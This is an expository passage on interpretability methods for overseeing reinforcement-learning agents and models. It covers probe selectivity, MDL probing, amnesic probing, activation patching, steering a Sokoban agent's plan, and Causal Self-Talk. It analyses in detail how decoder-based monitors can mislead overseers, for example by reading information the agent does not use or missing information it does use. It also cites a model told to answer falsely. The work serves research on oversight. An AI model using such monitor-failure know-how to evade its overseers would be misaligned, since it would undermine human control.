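However, random labels are an imperfect test of the decoder. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports a probe that scored 74.48 per cent on random tags, which made it look like the least selective probe in the comparison, although the other tests suggested the opposite. The researchers questioned the assumption that success on random tags must come from the probe alone. Pimentel and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, object that "love" is sometimes a noun and sometimes a verb, but always has the same tag in the random-label control task. A model that only memorises each word's tag is therefore best for the control task but not for the real one.

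### How much work does the decoder do?

Selectivity compares final accuracies. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, also count the effort of reaching them. Imagine sending someone the correct labels when they already have the hidden states. The first batch of t₁ labels costs log₂ K bits each, where K is the number of possible labels. Both sides then train the same decoder on the labels sent so far and use it to compress the next batch, and so on. A label to which the decoder gives probability q costs −log₂ q bits, so the total is

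L = t₁ log₂ K − Σ log₂ p(label | hidden state)

where the sum runs over the later labels and p comes from the decoder as it stood before each batch.

Suppose there are 10,000 labels for the four boxes, and two agents whose decoders both eventually give the right box a probability of 0.95. If one decoder reaches that probability after 100 labels, the total is about 930 bits. If the other guesses until it has seen 5,000 labels, the total is about 10,400 bits. The final readouts are equally accurate, but the key's position is much easier to find in the first agent's hidden state.

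Voita and Titov applied this to Hewitt and Liang's task, using a probe with two hidden layers. They also used a second code that sends the probe's weights explicitly, and the results from the two codes agreed closely. The table gives the results for the second code.

| ELMo layer | Accuracy, real tags (%) | Accuracy, random tags (%) | Length, real tags (kilobits) | Length, random tags (kilobits) |
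|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.7 | 96.3 | 163 | 267 |
| 1 | 97.5 | 91.9 | 85 | 470 |
| 2 | 97.3 | 89.4 | 103 | 612 |

In layer 0, the probe was more accurate on the random tags than on the real ones, but the random tags still took more bits to encode. In layer 1, a 5.6-point gap in accuracy corresponds to a more than fivefold difference in code length. Voita and Titov also found that code lengths changed little with probe size, so the result depends less on which size the researcher chooses.

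Another way to measure how much the decoder contributes to a readout is to compare decoders of several sizes. In the gridworld study of GPT-OSS-20B, a linear decoder identified 39.1 per cent of the squares on an 11 × 11 grid, and a decoder with a hidden layer of 1,024 units identified 75.7 per cent. The researchers conclude that the model stores the map in a non-linear form. The difference could also arise because the larger decoder computed more of the map itself.

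For the planned moves, they compared decoders with one, two and four layers. They argue that if the decoders were solving the navigation task themselves, the largest should do best. The two-layer decoder did best overall, and even the one-layer decoder got the first move right about half the time after the reasoning. This is only weak evidence against a decoder that plans, because with only 3,000 routes to learn from, the four-layer decoder may have overfitted.

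Pimentel and colleagues argue for using the decoder that performs best, rather than trusting only simple ones. They base this on mutual information, the number of bits that the hidden state carries about a fact. On average, no decoder can save more bits than this over guessing from base rates. The savings from any decoder are therefore a lower bound on the mutual information, and a weaker decoder gives a looser bound.

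Hewitt and Liang's concern still applies, because a powerful enough decoder can compute almost anything from a hidden state that preserves the input. One side measures how much information the hidden state contains, and the other measures how easy that information is to extract. An overseer cares about both, since the agent's own policy may be unable to use information that takes a large network to extract.

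But using a simple decoder does not solve the problem with the moved key. A decoder that stores only one number per box will still give 0.925 or 0.625, depending on the frequencies in its training data, so its output does not show what the agent believes.

### Testing the decoder when the agent is wrong

In ordinary episodes, an agent with a good memory is right about where the key is, so a decoder that tracks the agent's belief gives the same readout as one that tracks the key's actual location. The readouts differ when the agent has been misled, so an experimenter can test the decoder by moving the key from the red box to the blue box without the agent seeing. If the agent then opens the red box, a readout of "red" shows that the decoder is tracking the agent's belief, while "blue" shows that it is using a trace like the crooked lid. The experimenter has to train the decoder only on episodes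 in which nobody moves the key, or it will learn how often people move it.

An episode that misleads the agent also needs to look ordinary to it, because a decoder that fails on a strange-looking episode may be failing only because the episode is unfamiliar. Mendi and Bent, for example, found that a probe trained on three-line conversations performed near chance on full ones.

The gridworld study used mistakes the agent made on its own. At each step, the researchers decoded a map from the model's activations and found the best moves on it. On average, 57.9 per cent of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the decoded one. The decoder had learned from true grids, yet its errors partly matched the agent's, which suggests that the agent was acting sensibly on a faulty map.

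Some of these matches would occur by chance. On an open grid, two of the four moves usually lead towards the goal, so a map with the goal in a random place would make about half of the wrong moves look right. The match was well above that level on nearly open grids, at 88.4 per cent. It was 37.4 per cent in mazes, where chance is lower because often only one move is right. Overall, though, the agent's moves fitted the real grid better than they fitted the decoded map at every grid size. If the agent acted on exactly the decoded map, its moves should fit that map better. The researchers suggest that the decoder discards the model's uncertainty by choosing a single square for the agent and one for the goal. Their results improved when they allowed several candidate squares, but more candidates also make more moves count as right.

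### When the agent could know the truth

*When Does Reward Teach State?* (Allchin, 2026) avoids part of the problem by using tasks in which the agent's observations fully determine the state. The environment is a hidden automaton, a machine with a few states that updates its state with each symbol it receives. In one task, the state records whether the number of 1s so far is odd or even. At each step, the agent chooses the symbol with probability 0.5, and otherwise the environment draws it at random. The agent sees every symbol but never the state, and it earns a reward of 1 if the machine ends in an accepting state. An ideal agent's belief about the state would always be correct, so Allchin notes that the tasks don't test how agents track beliefs under uncertainty. However, missing observations cannot explain a poor readout.

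Allchin compared each agent's reward with the best achievable and trained a linear probe to name the automaton's state. The probe's score, called recovery, is

(acc − maj) / (1 − maj)

where acc is the probe's accuracy and maj is the accuracy of always naming the commonest state. A probe that is right 70 per cent of the time, when the commonest state comes up 40 per cent of the time, has a recovery of 0.5. As a further check, Allchin trained the same kind of recurrent network directly on the true states. It learned them, so any agent that failed to track the state had a network that could have done so.

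The main test used 153 randomly generated automata with 3 to 7 states, and five training runs on each. Of these, 103 were permutation automata, in which no symbol leads from two different states to the same one. An agent can often work out its current state from the last few symbols in the other 50, but not in a permutation automaton. Average recovery was below 0.5 for 86 of the 103 permutation automata and for 20 of the other 50.

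Agents rarely earned high reward without a decodable state. Among these 106 failures, the median reward was 0.48 of the best achievable, and only two agents reached 0.85. Some agents also earned low reward even though their state was decodable. In a task where the symbols had to end in 1000, the probe beat the most-common-state baseline by 62 points, but the agent earned only 0.41 of the best achievable reward. Across nine tasks with clearly suboptimal agents, the probe's advantage over the baseline ranged from 3 to 65 points. An overseer who saw only the poor reward could not tell which of these agents had lost track of the state. The automata are tiny compared with most environments, so these frequencies may not carry over.

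The low scores did not depend much on the decoder. With a non-linear probe, 103 of the 106 failures remained. Allchin also merged states that call for the same actions, since an agent might sensibly ignore the differences between them, and scored the probes again. This changed none of the results.

### What a blank readout means

Allchin could run these checks because the true state and the network's capacity were both known. When a decoder does no better than its baseline, it is usually unclear whether the hidden state lacks the information or the decoder cannot extract it. The measures that stop a decoder from memorising add to this uncertainty. *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021), a survey of methods for language models, warns that limiting the size of the probe and its training data could make complex structure impossible to find.

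In Sion's study, for example, the language model Gemma-4-31B-it reads a description of a branching graph and chooses between two first moves, A and B. Sion trained a probe to identify the second stop on the branch the model would not choose, using the model's activations just before its answer. The graphs came in related pairs, and the probe succeeded on a pair only if it picked the right stop from six candidates in both graphs. It succeeded on 2.0 per cent of 293 pairs, while guessing would succeed on 2.8 per cent. A baseline that used features of the text and the model's choice succeeded on 19.5 per cent.

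This could mean that the model does not represent the path it rejects. But Sion then found that the same kind of probe could not even identify labels printed in the prompt, although simpler probes read the model's choice almost perfectly. The probe represented each candidate by a fixed vector for its label, which worked poorly for finding labels in the activations. Taking the vectors from the place where the model reads each label raised the success rate to about 69 per cent.

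The probe's success was also ambiguous, because it could have found the rejected stop by elimination. Each graph had only two stops at that depth, one on each branch. A control that identified the stop on the chosen branch and then picked the other one succeeded for 81.8 per cent of pairs.

Sion therefore designed new pairs of graphs in which the rejected branch had two continuations. The graphs in each pair differed only in which continuation led to a reward. The model's choice and the candidates' vectors stayed the same, so the probe could not find the answer by elimination. It picked the right continuation 47.9 per cent of the time, against 50 per cent for guessing. As a positive control, Sion also tested whether the probe could identify a stop on the chosen branch from twelve candidates, which a working probe should be able to do. It succeeded only 39.9 per cent of the time, far below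 the 80 per cent that Sion had required in advance, so the result for the rejected branch was inconclusive.

With more data and a different layer, the probe passed the positive control at 88.6 per cent but still found the rejected continuation only 52.1 per cent of the time (95 per cent interval 48.0 to 55.7). This blank readout is more informative because the same set-up can read other facts about the route. The result still applies only to this kind of probe at one layer and one position in the text, and Sion does not claim that the model lacks the information.

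In the key task, the agent's behaviour can serve as the positive control. The shut boxes look the same, so an agent that opens the right one every time must have the key's position in its hidden state. If a decoder cannot recover that position, the decoder has failed, and a blank readout from it in other episodes is not evidence that the agent has forgotten.

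## Does the agent act on what the decoder reads?

Suppose the key task has only two boxes, red and blue, and the agent's hidden state is two numbers, c and g. Each is +1 for red and −1 for blue. The agent sets g when it sees the key drop, and it sets c when it passes a coloured sign in the corridor. The sign's colour matches the key's box in 95 per cent of episodes. The policy opens the box that g stands for and ignores c.

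A decoder that outputs c gets the sign's colour right every time. Its readout also agrees with the box the agent opens in 95 per cent of episodes, so its correlational faithfulness is high. But if an experimenter flips c while the agent is in the corridor, the agent still opens the same box, so it does not use the information the decoder reads from c.

If someone repaints the signs at random, the readout agrees with the agent's choice only 50 per cent of the time. An overseer can't detect this from the decoder's accuracy, because the decoder still identifies the sign correctly in every episode.

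Anyone who looked separately at the 5 per cent of episodes in which the sign and the key disagree would see the problem. If the sign had always matched the key, no recording of ordinary episodes could show which of the two numbers the agent acts on. An experimenter would have to change one of the numbers and see what the agent does.

### Removing, overwriting and swapping information

One test is to delete the information the decoder reads and check whether behaviour changes. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues introduced a version for language models, called amnesic probing, in 2021. The experimenter trains a linear decoder for a property, deletes the direction it uses, and repeats this with new decoders until no linear decoder does better than guessing. The experimenter then runs the rest of the network from the edited state. This work found that how well a property can be decoded need not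 match how much it matters to the task, as Tiwari, Davis and colleagues note in *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026).

If ŵ is the decoder's direction, scaled to length 1, deleting it from the hidden state h gives

h′ = h − (h · ŵ) ŵ

For the decoder that reads the sign, ŵ is (1, 0). The state (c, g) becomes (0, g), and the agent opens the same box as before.

Deletion can miss information that the agent uses. Suppose the hidden state held two copies of g and the policy added them. Deleting one copy would leave the sum with the same sign, so the agent's choice would not change. The repeated rounds of amnesic probing guard against this, at least for copies that a linear decoder can find.

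Deletion can also remove too much. Because c and g nearly always agree, training may give the decoder some weight on both. If the weights are equal, deleting the decoder's direction turns both (1, 1) and (−1, −1) into (0, 0). In 95 per cent of episodes the agent then has no record of where the key is, and its choices go wrong even though the policy ignores the sign. Also, g is never 0 in normal operation, so training did not determine how the policy responds to that value.

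A second test overwrites the information instead of deleting it. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, use the smallest edit that raises the decoder's score for a chosen label, w · h, to a level α:

h′ = h + (w / ‖w‖²) · max(0, α − w · h)

Suppose the state is (1, 1) and we want the decoder to output "blue". If the decoder reads only c, the edit changes the state to (−1, 1) and the agent still opens the red box. If the decoder weights both numbers equally, the edit changes the state to (−1, −1) and the agent opens the blue box. An experimenter who thought the decoder read the sign would conclude from the second result that the agent follows signs.

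The third test, activation patching, swaps in a state from another run. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (Huang and Chang, 2025) describes the procedure. We run the network on a source input and a target input, copy some activations from the source run into the target run, and let the target run continue. If its output moves towards the source run's output, the copied activations influence the output. In the key task, we could take the hidden state from an episode in which the key fell into the blue box and copy it into an episode in which the key fell into the red box.

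The network can reach any complete hidden state taken from a real run. But that state contains both c and g, so swapping it in cannot show which of them changed the agent's choice. Swapping only some of the numbers in the state is more specific, but it can create combinations that rarely or never occur in normal runs.

All three tests therefore need controls. A random edit of the same size shows how much disruption alone would change behaviour. Predicting a specific change, such as "the agent will open the blue box", also helps, because a damaged network is unlikely to produce that change by accident. These tests change the agent's hidden state. Editing the readout affects the agent only if it was built to take the readout as an input.

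### Steering an agent through its plan

Bush and colleagues' Sokoban agent does well on such tests. It uses a DRC (deep repeated ConvLSTM), a recurrent network that updates its three layers of memory three times before each move. It has no built-in model of the game to search, so if it plans, it learned to do so from reward.

Besides the direction in which a box will next leave each square ("box push direction"), Bush and colleagues decoded how the agent itself will next step onto the square ("agent approach direction"). Because the correct label for most squares is "never", plain accuracy would be misleading, so they scored each label by F1, which is

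F1 = 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall)

For the label "up", precision is the share of the decoder's "up" predictions that are correct, and recall is the share of true "up" squares that it labels "up". The average over the five labels was 0.80 to 0.86 for the agent's approach, depending on the layer, and 0.87 to 0.93 for box pushes. Decoders given the same square of the board instead of the memory almost always predicted "never" and scored 0.23 and 0.25.

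When the decoders also received the eight neighbouring squares as input, the baselines rose to 0.46 and 0.52. The best score for decoding box pushes from the agent's memory rose only from 0.93 to 0.95, so the agent keeps most of its plan for a square in its memory at that square. These baselines are small linear decoders, and a larger network might work out the route from the board, so the decoding results alone do not establish whether the agent follows a plan.

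For the interventions, they built 200 levels in which the agent could reach the boxes by a short or a long path, and 200 in which it could push a box to a target by a short or a long route. Left alone, the agent took the shorter option. The intervention had two parts:

1. At every step, they added the probe's vector for "never" to the agent's memory of each square on the short route.
2. They added the vector for the desired direction at the start of the long route, until the agent had made that move.

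An intervention counted as successful if the agent solved the level by the long route. The table compares vectors from trained probes with vectors of similar length from untrained probes, with results averaged over five probes of each kind.

| Layer edited | Agent's path, trained probe (%) | Agent's path, random (%) | Box's route, trained probe (%) | Box's route, random (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
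| 1 | 94.6 | 33.7 | 56.2 | 31.5 |
| 2 | 90.1 | 29.8 | 72.7 | 30.9 |
| 3 | 98.8 | 27.8 | 80.6 | 4.1 |

Random vectors worked about 30 per cent of the time in five of the six comparisons, and some random probes did much better than others. Apparently, disturbing the memory of the short route is sometimes enough to stop the agent from taking it. The trained vectors did better in every comparison, though by only 25 percentage points for box routes in the first layer.

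Bush and colleagues also decoded the agent's plan after the edits. In their examples, the plan switched to the long route. They had edited only the first square of that route, so the agent must have filled in the rest itself.

When they scaled the vectors, success fell if the edit was too weak or too strong. Editing more squares on the long route helped with weak edits and hurt with strong ones. Their explanation is that strong edits push the memory into states that don't occur in normal play.

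Dropping the "never" edits reduced success much more for the agent's own path than for box routes. This suggests that the agent plans its own path largely by avoiding squares marked "never", while its plans for boxes depend more on the directions.

The decoded routes also suggest how the agent forms its plan. In levels designed to make this visible, routes grew forward from boxes and backward from targets, several at a time, and some changed when a route turned out to be blocked. Bush and colleagues compare this to a bidirectional search. When they made the agent stand still for five steps before acting, the decoded plan matched the agent's later moves better with each update of its memory.

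In one set of levels, the agent blocks a corridor leading to another box if it pushes the nearest box straight onto its target. When the corridor was 14 squares long, the agent failed more than half of the levels unless it had at least three steps to think. In the paper's examples, the decoded path grew back from the far end of the corridor during the extra steps. When the path reached the entrance, the agent changed its plan for the first box.

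### How far the plan controls behaviour on hard levels

In Bush and colleagues' levels, both routes solved the puzzle, so the agent could follow the edits and still succeed. Taufeeque and colleagues tested a similar DRC agent on difficult levels from a standard collection. They used the smallest-edit method and measured how often editing one square changed the agent's action as intended. The next table also includes two probes that predict which box the agent will move next and which target it will fill.

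| Probe | F1 (%) | Intended change, average (%) | Intended change, best case (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction of boxes | 86.4 | 49.3 | 82.5 |
| Direction of the agent | 72.3 | 7.1 | 20.7 |
| Next box | 74.2 | 5.5 | 15.1 |
| Next target | 54.3 | 4.6 | 13.2 |

The best-case figure counts an edit as a success if any of the three alternative directions works without getting a box stuck in an obvious way. This gives each edit more chances to succeed, but it also accounts for the fact that the agent won't push a box against a wall if the box would later have to move away from it.

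The next-box probe was slightly more accurate than the probe for the agent's direction but had less effect on behaviour. An overseer could not rely on accuracy to rank these probes by their influence.

Differences between the tests could explain the gap between the 7.1 per cent for the agent's direction and the 90 to 99 per cent success that Bush and colleagues had in steering the agent's path. Bush and colleagues edited every square of the short route throughout the episode and offered another route that worked equally well. Taufeeque and colleagues edited one square, and the rest of the memory still held the old plan. They suggest that this contradiction causes some of the failures. When they stopped making edits that favoured a poor plan, the agent usually worked out a better one and followed it.

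The probe gives early warning of box moves, correctly predicting at least 90 per cent of them 50 steps in advance. It was less reliable at the start of a level, when the agent sometimes walks in a circle without touching a box. When a circle began, the probe's F1 was 51 per cent, compared with 68 per cent at matched moments in other episodes, but the score rose faster than usual while the agent circled. Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that the agent circles to gain time to finish its plan. When they replaced a circle with the same number of forced waiting steps, the agent then made the same moves as it had after circling for at least 30 steps in at least 60 per cent of levels.

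They are less convinced than Bush and colleagues that the agent searches, which they define as generating several plans, predicting how well each would turn out and choosing the best. They saw the agent replace one plan with another, but found no sign that it held competing plans at the same time and compared their values. A probe for the value of each plan failed, and extra thinking time did not help the agent more on levels where a standard search algorithm needed more work. They have low confidence in this conclusion because the agent could be searching with a different measure of value. The decoded plan may show an overseer what the agent intends, but not which alternatives it rejected or why.

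### Reading the plan without a decoder

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, then looked for the plan directly in the network's numbers. Each of the three layers has 32 channels, and each channel holds one number for every square. They inspected all 96 channels and found 20 that show where boxes will move, 10 that show where the agent will move and 29 that combine several directions. A high value at a square in a "box right" channel means that a box there will be pushed right. They could not interpret 21 channels.

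To test whether the agent relies on these 59 path channels, they erased what the channels had carried over from earlier steps and let the network recompute them from the current observation. This keeps the channels closer to their normal values than setting them to zero would. Erasing the path channels lowered the share of levels the agent solved by 57.6 percentage points. Erasing the other 37 channels lowered it by 10.5 points, while erasing the same number of randomly chosen path channels lowered it by 41.3. The plan is therefore mostly in the path channels, though the others also contribute.

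Editing the channels also gave better control than editing along a probe's direction. By the best-case measure, edits to the box channels changed the action as intended 86.3 per cent of the time, compared with 82.5 per cent for the box probe. For the agent's own movement, the figures were 53.2 per cent for the channels and 20.7 per cent for the probe. The agent therefore used this information more than the probe experiment had suggested. The test included steps when the agent was pushing a box, although the channels for its own movement matter only when it is not.

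The edits worked most often, 99.7 per cent of the time, on four channels that are of little use as a warning because they hold only the agent's next action.

Taufeeque and colleagues also found how the network builds the plan. Some of its weights start a path at a box or a target, and others extend it one square at a time, forwards from boxes and backwards from targets. Walls and other obstacles add negative values, which spread back along the path and erase its last few squares so that another route can form. To test this account, they multiplied the path-extending weights by 1.4. The agent, trained on 10 × 10 boards, then solved a 40 × 40 level.

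This analysis also shows a limit of the box-push probe, whose label covers only the next push from each square. When two boxes need to cross the same square at different times and in different directions, the network holds the later move in a long-term channel until the first box has passed. The readout would leave out that later move.

Taufeeque and colleagues mostly analyzed a single trained network, but they found similar channels and path-extending weights in four others. Like the earlier probes, their method of reading the plan relies on the network's memory having the same layout as the board.

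### Decodable information that does not change the output

Rodrigues and Kang (2026), in *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models*, found a case where decoding worked but the interventions did not. A hierarchical reasoning model solves grid puzzles by repeatedly refining two recurrent states, updating the low-level state several times for each update of the high-level state. It produces its answer from the high-level state. The model learns from solved puzzles rather than from reward, but its memory changes step by step, as an agent's does.

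In Sudoku, linear probes on the high-level state predicted whether a cell broke the row, column or box rule with about 88 per cent accuracy. In mazes, a probe predicted whether the model's path was valid with 95.7 per cent accuracy. Deleting the probes' directions had almost no effect on the solutions, and no more than deleting random directions. However, setting the whole high-level state to zero in every round lowered cell accuracy in Sudoku by 19.3 points and the share of valid paths in mazes by 32.5 points.

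Decoding also gave little indication of where the model stored its route through a maze. Probes predicted whether the path was valid almost as well from the low-level state (92.1 per cent) as from the high-level one. But replacing the low-level state with one from another maze lowered the share of valid paths by 43 to 56 percentage points from the fifth round onwards, while replacing the high-level state had little effect until the last round.

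Rodrigues and Kang then tried a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites an activation vector as a sum of a few features chosen from a large learned set. Deleting the 50 most active features lowered Sudoku accuracy by 3.63 points, and deleting 50 random ones lowered it by 3.40. They conclude that the model spreads its computation across the whole state. But the model could still be using the decoded facts. If it holds the same fact along several directions, as in the example with two copies of g, deleting one would have little effect.

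An agent can also use only part of the direction that a decoder reads. Tiwari and colleagues studied a probe that separates true from false statements in the activations of the language model Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, which they had told to answer incorrectly. Deleting the probe's whole direction changed the model's answer on 18.1 per cent of statements. They then asked which parts of the direction were responsible for this effect.

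A sparse autoencoder with 16,384 features breaks the probe's score into contributions:

w · h ≈ Σᵢ fᵢ (w · dᵢ)

Here dᵢ is the direction of feature i and fᵢ is how active it is. Tiwari and colleagues ranked the features by |w · dᵢ|, which measures how closely they line up with the probe, and separately by how sensitive the model's choice between "True" and "False" is to them. The two rankings shared only about 12 per cent of their top features. The researchers also trained a method for selecting features that took each feature's activity into account. The table shows the effect of deleting 16 features of each kind.

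| Features deleted | Answers changed (%) | Relative shift in the probe's score |
|---|---|---|
| Selected using activity | 17.6 | 0.40 |
| High in both rankings | 12.1 | 0.05 |
| Most aligned with the probe | 6.1 | 0.16 |
| Most sensitive output | 5.4 | 0.06 |
| Random | 0.8 | 0.00 |

Deleting the features most aligned with the probe changed the probe's score three times as much as deleting the shared features, but changed half as many answers. This is partly because a feature can be closely aligned with the probe but rarely active. So the features a probe weights most heavily are a poor guide to what the model acts on.

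Some of the difference may come from choosing and testing features on the same statements. With features chosen on one half of the statements and tested on the other, deleting shared features changed 12.2 per cent of answers, and deleting features ranked high only by the probe changed 8.5 per cent. The model still answered "True" or "False" every time, so the deletions had not simply broken it. But they did not make it honest either, since in one test 86 of the 90 changed answers went from "True" to "False", and accuracy fell from 40 to 33 per cent.

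### Used information that is hard to decode

Huang and Chang found mismatches in both directions in a vision transformer they trained to count between one and ten black shapes, which it did perfectly. This type of network splits an image into patches and keeps a vector for each patch, along with a summary vector for the whole image. It produces its answer from the summary vector.

They took an image with two shapes, A and B, and removed B to make a second image. The network answered "2" for the first and "1" for the second. They then copied the vector for A from the first run into the second. In the middle layers, this changed the answer from "1" to "2". A is in the same place in both images, so its vector from the first run must already have contained information about the total number of shapes.

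Linear probes recovered little about the count from these middle-layer vectors. In the final layers, probes could read the count from the shapes' vectors more than 90 per cent of the time, but swapping those vectors no longer changed the answer. From the middle layers onwards, probes could also read the count from the summary vector more than 90 per cent of the time, but swapping that vector changed the answer only in the final layers.

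Timing explains much of this. By the final layers, the summary vector has already collected the count, so the network no longer needs it from the other vectors. In the middle layers, the summary vector is still receiving information, which can overwrite what the experimenter pasted in. A recurrent agent could behave similarly if it copied the key's position from one part of its memory to another before choosing a box. Intervening at one moment would then not show whether the agent uses the same information at another moment.

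The middle-layer result is less surprising given that the swap only had to change the answer from "1" to "2", whereas the probe had to identify the exact count out of ten. With three or four shapes, swaps often raised the answer without restoring the full count, which suggests that the vectors held only a rough version of the count. Huang and Chang saw the same patterns in 20 pairs of images, but tested only one trained network.

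A fact that the agent uses but the decoder reads poorly may be the more serious problem for monitoring. An overseer can check a suspicious readout by intervening on it, but has no reason to investigate a weak one.

These three networks show that decoding accuracy can be high when the decoded information has almost no effect on behaviour, and low when it has a large effect. None of them is a reinforcement-learning agent, so they do not show how often such mismatches occur in one.

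### What a successful intervention leaves open

When an edit changes behaviour as predicted, it shows that the network can respond to that change, but not whether it normally relies on the same information. Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026) make this point in *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*. They gave language models a list of pairs, each linking a name to a one-word task, followed by distracting text and a question about one name. When a probe's answer differed from the model's, they pushed the hidden state from the model's answer towards the probe's, by half the hidden state's length.

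For the fully trained Pythia-1.4B, an open language model, this push corrected 174 of 271 wrong answers, while random pushes of the same length corrected 21. Accuracy across all test questions rose from 32 to 75 per cent. The probe's direction can clearly control the answer, but Ravulapalli and Chadha caution that this does not show that the unmodified model uses it. A push this large may have effects that the much smaller differences between ordinary hidden states do not.

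An edit can also fail because the decoder gives the wrong answer. At an early point in training, pushing the model towards the probe's answer corrected only 56 of 298 errors, but pushing it towards the true answer corrected 239, so the model could already be steered at that stage. The edits towards the probe's answer may have failed because that answer was often wrong, though the saved results lack the data needed to confirm this.

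Ravulapalli and Chadha also give a small example of how a decoder can be right whenever a model is wrong. In a version with the two boxes, the policy always scores red 0, and scores blue −1 if the key is in the blue box and −2 if it is in the red one. The agent picks the box with the higher score, so it always opens red. The key's position changes blue's score, but not by enough to change the choice. A decoder could still read the position correctly every time, including every time the agent fails, and an overseer might wrongly conclude that the information never reached the policy.

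Many agents instead pick actions at random, with probability proportional to the exponential of each action's score. If this agent did so, it would open the blue box 27 per cent of the time when the key is there and 12 per cent when it is not. An experimenter who looked only at the most likely action would miss this difference. Experimenters who intervene should therefore measure changes in action probabilities as well as in the actions chosen.

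Even a clean result may not show what the edited information represents. Suppose we overwrite "red" with "blue" in the four-box task and the agent opens the blue box. The edit may have changed where the agent believes the key is or which box it plans to open. To distinguish these, we could train an agent that is told only on its return whether to open the box with the key or avoid it. If we edit its hidden state in the corridor and then tell it to avoid the key, it will avoid the blue box if the edit changed its belief and open it if the edit changed its plan.

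## Can an agent be built so that its readout drives what it does?

Bush and colleagues had to edit their Sokoban agent's memory to steer it, because their probes' readouts went only to the researchers. An overseer would find it simpler to edit the readout itself and see whether the agent acts on the change. This would test the readout and provide a way to correct the agent. Roy and colleagues trained agents that allow such edits in a simple task, and two designs from 2026 give the policy an explicit belief as input.

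### Why editing an ordinary readout changes nothing

Let h be the policy, so that the action probabilities are π(t) = h(m(t)). Neither h nor the memory update f takes the readout z(t) as an input, so editing the readout or removing the decoder changes no later memory or action. Roy and colleagues therefore call causal faithfulness structurally impossible for an ordinary decoder. A larger decoder or more training data would not help.

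They still start from a decoder because people can choose what it outputs, it works on networks of any size, and it need not disturb the agent. The obvious alternative is to make the agent compute its actions from concepts people defined in advance. This guarantees that the concepts affect its actions, but it changes the agent much more, and the representations that lead to the most reward are often not the ones people can read.

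### Feeding the readout back in

A simple repair is to give the agent its own readout as an extra input:

m(t+1) = f([x(t+1), z(t)], m(t))

Roy and colleagues call this a re-routed decoder. Editing z(t) can now change the agent's behaviour, but training does little to make f rely on z(t), because the decoder computes z(t) from m(t), which f already receives.

The readout can even be a worse guide than the memory. In the earlier example of the moved key, the best decoder gave red a probability of 0.925 when p was 0.1. Roy and colleagues feed back a random sample from such probabilities, so this agent would receive "red" in 92.5 per cent of episodes and a random other colour in the rest. The agent would be right 92.5 per cent of the time if it used its memory and opened the red box, but only about 86 per cent of the time if it followed the sample, so training for reward would teach it to ignore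 the readout.

### Causal Self-Talk

Roy and colleagues treat the fed-back readout as a message from the agent to itself. The message is useless because sender and receiver have the same information. Their method, Causal Self-Talk (CST), takes information away from the receiver during training. In the key task it would work like this:

1. The agent sees the key drop into the red box and walks into the corridor. At time t, its memory is m(t) and its decoder outputs the message z(t) = "red".
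2. The training procedure replaces m(t) with m(t′), a memory from earlier in the same episode. Suppose it dates from before the key dropped.
3. The agent updates this old memory with the current message and the next image, which gives m̃(t+1) = f([x(t+1), z(t)], m(t′)).
4. The policy reads the result and gives π̃(t+1) = h(m̃(t+1)). The agent continues from there.
5. The training procedure adjusts the weights so that the reset agent does well.

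The old memory contains nothing about the key, and the corridor images show only walls, so the reset agent can find the right box only if f uses the message. Any moment t can be paired with any earlier moment t′, so the number of possible training cases from one episode grows with the square of its length.

There are three versions of CST, which differ in what counts as doing well.

CST-RL trains the reset agent to earn reward. The agent is reset while it is in the environment and has to continue with the old memory. The usual reinforcement-learning algorithm then increases the discounted reward that follows, so this version needs no extra loss. It does need extra experience, because the resets have to happen while the agent is acting in the environment. If t′ is always the start of the episode, CST-RL amounts to erasing the whole memory at random moments and keeping only the message.

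CST-MR, for memory reconstruction, trains the reset agent to recover the memory it would have had:

L_MR = ‖ m̃(t+1) − m(t+1) ‖²

This version can use recordings of ordinary episodes. It is also the most demanding, because the memory may hold details that the message leaves out, such as how far the agent has walked down the corridor.

CST-PD, for policy distillation, trains the reset agent to act as it would have acted without the reset:

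L_PD = Σ γ(Δt) · D_KL( π(t+Δt) ‖ π̃(t+Δt) )

The sum runs over the steps after the reset, and γ sets each step's weight. Suppose the normal agent is back at the boxes and opens red with probability 0.97 and each other box with probability 0.01. If the reset agent ignores the message and gives all four boxes 0.25, this step adds 1.22 to the loss (for γ = 1). If it uses the message to match the normal agent's probabilities, the step adds nothing. CST-PD also works on recordings.

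Reward and imitation train the reset agent differently when the normal agent has a fault. Suppose a flickering light in the corridor makes the normal agent open the blue box, even though the key is in the red one and the readout is "red". CST-RL rewards the reset agent for opening the red box, so the reset agent learns to follow the message, but the message still fails to predict what the normal agent does. CST-PD trains the reset agent to imitate the normal agent and open the blue box. It can't learn to do this from the message "red" alone, so the loss stays high in those episodes. Roy and colleagues note that CST-RL did well in their task partly because an accurate message also earns reward there, which may not hold in other tasks.

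### Fetching ducks

They tested this in a duck task called DaxDucks, set in a building with five rooms. Each trial starts with the agent in the middle room and an identical-looking duck in each of the four outer rooms. The ducks are tagged "dax", "gavagai", "kleeg" and "plork", and a line of text gives the agent the tag of the duck to fetch. The agent can learn a duck's tag only by entering its room and looking straight at it.

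Touching any duck ends the trial, but only the right one earns a reward. The agent then returns to the middle room and receives a new instruction. Between trials, the simulator shuffles the tags with a probability of 10 per cent and otherwise leaves them in place. The agent therefore does better if it remembers where each tag was and notices when that memory is out of date. An episode lasts 5,000 steps however many trials the agent completes, and trained agents earned about 200 reward per episode.

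The agent's memory is an LSTM with 512 units. Roy and colleagues tried two kinds of message. The one-hot message gives a room for each of the four tags. The language message is one sentence that places the instructed tag in one of the coloured rooms. The training labels for both are the true positions from the simulator.

CST-RL, CST-PD and CST-MR all reset the memory to its state at the start of the episode. In CST-RL, a reset occurred with probability 0.03 at each step, or about once every 33 steps. CST-PD used recordings cut into blocks averaging about 33 steps and compared the two policies until the end of each block. CST-MR simulated a reset at every step.

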